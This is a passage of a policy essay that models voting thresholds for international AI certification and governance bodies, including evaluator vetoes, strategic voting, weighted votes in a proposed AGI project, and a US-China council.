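| Objections needed to refuse | Hazards caught | Safe systems refused | Hazardous systems certified, per 1,000 tested | Safe systems refused, per 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41% | 0.03 | 369 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 0.7 | 73 |
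| 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% | 5.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% | 26 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% | 67 | 0.01 |

If refusal took three objections instead of one, the body would certify about 361 more safe systems, but also nearly six more hazardous ones. Between these two rules, the veto would be better only if certifying a hazardous system did more than about 63 times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

Requiring two objections to block a certificate is the best of the five thresholds if certifying a hazardous system does between about 13 and 461 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. A veto is best only when the ratio is higher than that. The ratio might be that high for a system that could help someone cause a pandemic, but it would not be for one that gives bad shopping advice.

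Suppose that all five evaluators test a system that already has a certificate, for instance because someone has reported a new problem. If the body can suspend the certificate only by consensus, and each evaluator objects if it finds no hazard, all five must detect the hazard. The body then suspends only 32.8 per cent of hazardous systems (last row of the table), although the same evaluators with the same tests would have refused a first certificate to 99.97 per cent of them.

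The difference would be smaller if evaluators that found nothing stayed silent, since silence does not prevent consensus. A body could also avoid the problem by letting one evaluator suspend a certificate for, say, 30 days, after which a majority would have to confirm the suspension. Or certificates could expire after a year, so that a member that wanted to keep a system on the market would need the others to agree to a renewal instead of just blocking a suspension.

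### When the evaluators make the same mistakes

The five evaluators may not be independent. They may use the same benchmark, or all depend on the developer for the same limited access. Suppose that in half of cases they rely on a single shared test, so that all five raise an alarm or none does.

If one objection is enough to refuse a system, the body now catches 90 per cent of hazards instead of 99.97 per cent, and it still refuses about 25 per cent of safe systems. A majority of three catches 87 per cent of hazards and refuses 5 per cent of safe systems. Giving each evaluator a veto adds little protection when they are likely to miss the same hazard. Requiring consensus to suspend now removes 56 per cent of hazardous systems instead of 33 per cent, because the evaluators agree more often.

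The common methods that the network is developing to make evaluations comparable would make it easier to tell whether two institutes found the same thing, but they could also lead all the institutes to miss the same problems. A certification body could reduce this risk by requiring a common core test and letting each evaluator add tests of its own.

### When a single objection decides

The calculation also assumes that each evaluator objects whenever its test raises an alarm. *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a theoretical paper on juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, explains why even well-meaning voters might not do so when a decision must be unanimous. If a jury can convict only unanimously, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who realizes this may treat the others' votes as evidence of guilt and vote to convict despite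 personal doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that unanimity can therefore lead to many mistaken convictions as well as mistaken acquittals, and that a larger jury can convict the innocent more often.

A body that certifies by consensus has the same structure, with approval in place of conviction. An evaluator's objection makes a difference only if the other four approve. Suppose one system in ten is hazardous and the other four vote according to their tests. If they all approve and the fifth evaluator's test raises an alarm, the system has only about a 1 in 460 chance of being hazardous. The fifth evaluator should therefore assume the alarm is false and approve the system, unless certifying a hazardous system would do more than 461 times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

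The other evaluators can reason in the same way, however, so their approval is weaker evidence than it seems. Let *s* be the probability that an evaluator approves a system despite an alarm. It then approves a hazardous system with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s* and a safe one with probability 0.9 + 0.1*s*. If a hazardous certificate does 50 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, an evaluator with an alarm is indifferent between approving and objecting when:

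50 × 0.1 × 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8*s*)⁴ = 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1*s*)⁴

The left side is proportional to the expected harm from approving, and the right side to the expected harm from objecting. The solution is *s* ≈ 0.2, so evaluators suppress about one alarm in five.

| Rule | Hazards caught | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| One objection refuses, sincere voting | 99.97% | 41% |
| One objection refuses, strategic voting | 99.4% | 34% |
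| One objection refuses, strategic voting, ten evaluators | 99.1% | 38% |
| Two of five objections refuse | 99.3% | 8% |

When evaluators vote strategically, the veto catches hardly any more hazards than the two-objection rule, but it refuses about four times as many safe systems. Adding five more evaluators makes both kinds of error more common, because each one relies more on the others and suppresses about half of its alarms. Under the two-objection rule, none of the five would gain by voting against its own test result.

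The basic jury model leaves out discussion. If evaluators all want to reach the right decision and share their results before voting, they can judge the combined evidence, and the voting rule matters much less. Publishing each evaluator's findings would also make it harder to suppress a warning.

Evaluators may also have different goals. A national institute might protect a domestic company or try to keep out a foreign competitor. The next table shows the case where one of the five evaluators ignores its test result and the other four vote sincerely.

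| Objections needed to refuse or suspend | Hazards caught if one evaluator always protects the system | Safe systems refused if one evaluator always opposes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 34% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.01% |

If certifying a system requires consensus, one hostile evaluator can keep every system off the market. One friendly evaluator can likewise keep every certified system on the market if suspending certification requires consensus. The body could exclude the evaluator from the developer's home country, much as the OPCW excludes the accuser and the accused from votes on challenge inspections. That would stop a friendly evaluator from blocking a suspension unless the home country has an ally, but it would not stop a rival from objecting to everything.

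### Certifying countries instead of systems

An international body could certify countries instead of testing individual AI systems. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose rules and oversight meet international standards. Other countries could enforce the standards by banning imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body and points to the IMO and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which monitor how countries regulate ships and aircraft.

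A developer would be less able to block this kind of certification, because the international body would examine the regulator and not the model. The regulator would still need access to the model, but it could require that access by law. The home country would keep its de facto veto, since inspectors could hardly assess a regulator that refused to cooperate.

The abstract of the proposal by Trager and colleagues does not explain how members would vote, and the voting rule would matter a great deal. Suspending one system affects one company, but suspending a country could close export markets to all its companies, including those that follow the rules. Other members would probably hesitate to do that to a major trading partner. If suspension required consensus, the country or an ally could block it.

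Countries could partly get around such a veto by imposing their own import bans. But as in the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Union could make much stronger threats than a small country could.

### Weighted votes

Forethought, a research organisation, has suggested Intelsat as a model for a multinational project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work as well as people can. The project would develop AI and not just certify it, but its members would have to make some of the same decisions as the members of a certification body.

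Under Intelsat's first agreements, each member's votes depended on its use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so no decision could pass without it. On 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support for these decisions.

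If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent for decisions on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches. European members acting together could therefore delay such a decision, but not stop it if the other three sided with the United States. A certification body could similarly let one objection hold up a certificate for 60 days, after which the objection would lapse unless a second evaluator supported it.

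In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. They may usually have agreed, or European governments may have given way because they knew they would lose after 60 days. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty and stresses that many of the details are probably wrong. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founding members would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries that meet certain conditions, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no votes.

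The United States could decide ordinary matters alone and block any decision. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and excluding an applicant. Under the proposal's summary, two-thirds of the nine founding members must also agree, so any four of them could block a major decision. The draft treaty omits this condition.

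The draft does not explain how to treat equity without votes, and a treaty based on it would need to settle this. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent and the vote counted only the equity held by countries, the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, enough for the United States to make major decisions alone.

Under the draft, member countries would also need the organisation's approval, much like a licence, to train very large models outside the project. This approval is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently give or refuse it alone.

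Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to physical switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and the model's weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. If a founder could use a switch alone, it would have a de facto veto over the whole project, whatever its share of the votes.

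### A veto for two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans would threaten humanity's survival. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, initially made up of the two countries, would decide by unanimous consensus. The council would approve challenge inspections, set budgets and appoint the head of the technical body, whose divisions would track chips and evaluate models.

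| Decision | Forethought's draft treaty | MIRI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a powerful model | Two-thirds of votes to deploy it | General limits on training; the summary gives no separate vote for each model |
| Inspect a member suspected of cheating | Enforcement needs two-thirds of votes | The United States and China must both agree |
| Run the technical work | A majority of votes, which the United States has alone | The United States and China must agree on the budget and the director |
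| Admit or exclude a member | Two-thirds of votes to exclude an applicant | Not covered in the summary's account of the council |

Under MIRI's proposal, China and the United States could each block a challenge inspection on its own territory, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the suspected country no vote. Blocking an inspection would not end the limits on training or the routine tracking of chips, but it would leave the other government's suspicion unresolved. The two countries could also fail to agree on a director, which would leave the post empty, as happened with the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body.

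Replacing unanimity with a simple majority would change nothing while the council has two members with one vote each, because a majority would still require both votes. The council could use reverse consensus, so that an inspection goes ahead unless both governments vote to stop it. Neither government could then legally block an inspection of itself, but inspectors would still need physical access to the data centre.
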